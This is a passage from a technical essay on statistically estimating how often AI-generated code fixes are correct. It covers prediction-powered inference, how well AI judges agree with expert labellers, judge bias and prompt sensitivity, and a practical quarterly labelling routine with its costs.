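Here n is the number of expert labels and N is the number of fixes that only the judge assessed. N is large, so the second term is small. If the judge usually agrees with the experts, the differences between its labels and theirs vary less than the expert labels do, so the margin shrinks. A biased judge does not bias the estimate, because the labelled sample measures the bias. This holds only if the labelled fixes are a random sample from the same log and the team did not use them to tune the judge. Angelopoulos and colleagues trace the formula to the "difference estimator" of survey statistics.

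Basic prediction-powered inference can be less precise than using the labels alone if the predictor is poor. If the team used acceptance as the prediction, the predictions would disagree with the experts on about half of the fixes, and the standard error would be 2.7 points instead of 2.1. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the predictions by a weight calculated from the data. A weight of zero uses only the labels, and a weight of one gives the basic method. Chen, Lu and colleagues proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that the best version for yes-or-no verdicts uses the accuracy within each predicted group. Two-group weighting already does this for acceptance, so a team that uses it gains nothing more by applying prediction-powered inference to the same telemetry.

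*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) tested the approach on 568 conversations that experts had already labelled as risky or safe. An AI judge labelled about 65.5% of them risky, 13 percentage points more than the experts did. The researchers then hid all but 100 of the expert labels and estimated the rate of risky conversations, repeating this 1,000 times. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should, while intervals based on the judge alone did so far too rarely. The same method can be applied to code fixes, but how many expert labels it saves will depend on how well the judge agrees with experts about code.

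### AI judges as a third instrument

Like telemetry, an AI judge can cover every fix, but it also reads the code each time, which a busy developer may not do. Its verdicts could therefore predict expert labels much better than telemetry does. If a judge passed 95% of correct fixes and 30% of wrong ones in the running example, its verdicts would have a correlation of 0.68 with correctness. About 220 expert labels combined with those verdicts would then give the same precision as 400 expert labels alone.

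Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' September 2026 study of follow-up fixes is a good example of how to check a model judge against human labels. Two annotators independently labelled 50 pairs of pull requests, deciding whether the later one repaired the earlier one. They agreed on 45, for a kappa of 0.77. The researchers used those 45 pairs to develop a judge based on Claude Opus 4.8, then tested it on new samples of 50 agent pairs and 50 human pairs, labelled by one annotator. On the agent pairs, kappa between the judge and the annotator was 0.78.

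The fresh samples matter because a judge will do well on the pairs its developers used to refine it. The researchers also checked agent and human code separately. In each group, 27 of the judge's 30 "direct fix" verdicts were right, so bias towards either group is unlikely to explain the result of the study's comparison.

The similar kappas do not show that the judge can replace experts in general. When the labels also distinguished related changes from unrelated ones, kappa fell to 0.46 between judge and human and 0.60 between humans. The task was also narrower than deciding whether a fix is correct. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used the 90% precision to lower their estimate of the share of agent changes needing repair from 4.5% to 4.1%, but a full correction would also add the repairs that the judge missed.

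Google's study of patch rubrics is closer to the question of correctness. After engineers had edited a rubric for each bug, Shi and colleagues gave the rubrics to Gemini 2.5 Pro and compared its verdicts with those of three human raters:

| Patches | Kappa | Share of the judge's "valid" verdicts that were right | Share of valid patches it recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those on which the raters were unanimous | 0.75 | 80% | 94% |
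| All 115, after the raters had settled disagreements | 0.57 | 65% | 93% |

A company that checked its judge only on clear cases would overestimate the judge's accuracy. On the full set, the judge called about 43% more patches valid than the humans did (0.93 / 0.65 ≈ 1.43), so its raw pass rate would have been far too high. Engineers also had to revise 44 of the 50 draft rubrics. The team can reuse a rubric for every new patch to the same bug, which suits a fixed test set, but production fixes mostly address new problems that have no rubric yet.

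A judge can be useful as a filter and still measure accuracy poorly. Meta's judge for its test-repair agent passed 80.7% of the acceptable patches but also 61.5% of the unacceptable ones. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by the difference between these rates, s − f, which is about 0.19 here, so correcting the judge's pass rate would multiply errors by about five. Maddila and colleagues had tuned the judge to be right when it rejected a patch, rather than to measure how many patches were acceptable. A company that uses a judge as a filter also needs another way to measure the fixes that get through, because the judge has approved all of them.

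The judge's accuracy can vary by type of problem too. Cambronero and colleagues' patch filter at Google, tested on bugs that came with a reproduction test, gave no meaningful improvement for the two most common types, data races and uninitialised values. They suspect that the judge approved patches that stopped a data race by adding a lock, even when developers would reject the patch because the lock made other code wait too long. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) presents a version of the correction for such cases, which samples and adjusts each group separately.

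#### When the judge or the fixing model changes

A new judge makes different mistakes, so the old correction no longer applies. Changing the prompt can also affect a judge's accuracy. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked AI judges to choose the better of two pieces of code and varied only the wording around them. When a GPT-based judge assessed test-writing tasks, adding a distraction to the prompt cut its accuracy from 77.46% to 62.51%. Prompt wording also shifted verdicts on code repairs. A company should therefore record the judge's model version and exact prompt along with its scores.

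If the team replaces the judge, it can test the new one fairly easily on fixes that experts have already labelled. Replacing the fixing model is harder to handle because the existing labels describe the old model's fixes, and the judge may be better or worse at detecting the new model's mistakes.

Correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can reverse their ranking. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models' answers to biology questions using a judge whose s − f was 0.38 for the first model and 0.09 for the second. The second model was 4.8 points more accurate, but a Rogan–Gladen correction that shared one set of error rates between the models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model ranked them correctly but, with such a weak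 judge, still overestimated the lead at 14.9 points.

A company that upgrades its fixing model should expect to pay for new labels before it reports whether accuracy improved. Cambronero and colleagues reduce the effect of shifting judge scores by passing a fixed percentage of patches instead of every patch above a fixed score. This keeps the number of patches developers see fairly steady, but the accuracy of those patches can still change.

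### A workable routine

The team with 10,000 fixes a quarter could reasonably collect 400 new labels and 100 repeated ones each quarter. For the new labels, it randomly samples the quarter's accepted and unaccepted fixes in proportion to the size of each group, then uses the labels to estimate current accuracy. If the team has an AI judge, it runs the judge on the whole log and uses the same labels to correct the judge's results.

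The team uses the 100 repeated labels to detect changes in the engineers' standards. It chooses these fixes once, includes some borderline ones, and mixes them unmarked into the queue every quarter. Since the fixes stay the same, any change in the share labelled correct beyond ordinary inconsistency comes from the labellers. Suppose engineers change 10 labels from correct to wrong and 2 from wrong to correct. The share labelled correct falls by 8 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 6.6 points, so standards have probably become stricter, and the team should say so beside its accuracy figure. Engineers may remember some of the fixes, which would hide part of a change, so it helps to have a few people who haven't seen the fixes label them too.

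The team should also report accuracy by problem type, and an overall figure for a fixed mix of problems. With ten equally common types, 400 labels give only 40 per type, so the margin of error at 80% accuracy is 12 points. Pooling four quarters of labels cuts it to about 6 points but hides changes within the year. Even rough figures by type are useful alongside acceptance rates, because the team can retrain the model where accuracy is low and consider dropping rules that produce correct fixes developers don't want, as ByteDance did with BitsAI-CR.

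The team should always report the acceptance rate with its denominator, preferably by giving the counts of fixes generated, shown and accepted. It should also count acceptances and reverts at a set age. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, for example, left out changes with less than 30 days of follow-up. Half of the repairs in those 30 days came within the first week, so a seven-day figure can give an early warning if the team compares it only with other seven-day figures.

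A team that wants to check accuracy more often than quarterly needs a different kind of interval, because checking ordinary confidence intervals repeatedly will eventually produce a false alarm. Merad and colleagues' software library includes "confidence sequences", which limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however many batches the team checks. Each batch still needs enough expert labels for a reliable estimate, so weekly checks require more labeling than quarterly ones.

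#### Whether the labels are worth their cost

The obvious objection to this routine is that it takes senior engineers away from more valuable work. If two engineers each spend three minutes on all 500 fixes, labeling takes 50 hours a quarter. If the second engineer labeled only 125 of them, the total would fall to about 31 hours, and the team could still estimate how often the two disagree.

That is modest for a system of this size. If developers spend one minute on each of half the 10,000 fixes, they use 83 hours a quarter reading them, and without labels the company does not know how many of the accepted fixes are wrong. The objection is much stronger for large repairs, because at an hour per label the full routine would take 1,000 hours, which few companies would pay for. A good AI judge helps most there because it is much cheaper than an expert. Merad and colleagues put expert review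 in fields such as healthcare and law at several dollars per item, compared with cents for a judge's verdict.

A smaller team can label just 100 new fixes a quarter, once each. At three minutes per fix, this takes five hours and gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. That is too imprecise to track small improvements, but it would show whether a system with a 60% acceptance rate produces correct fixes about 60% or 85% of the time.
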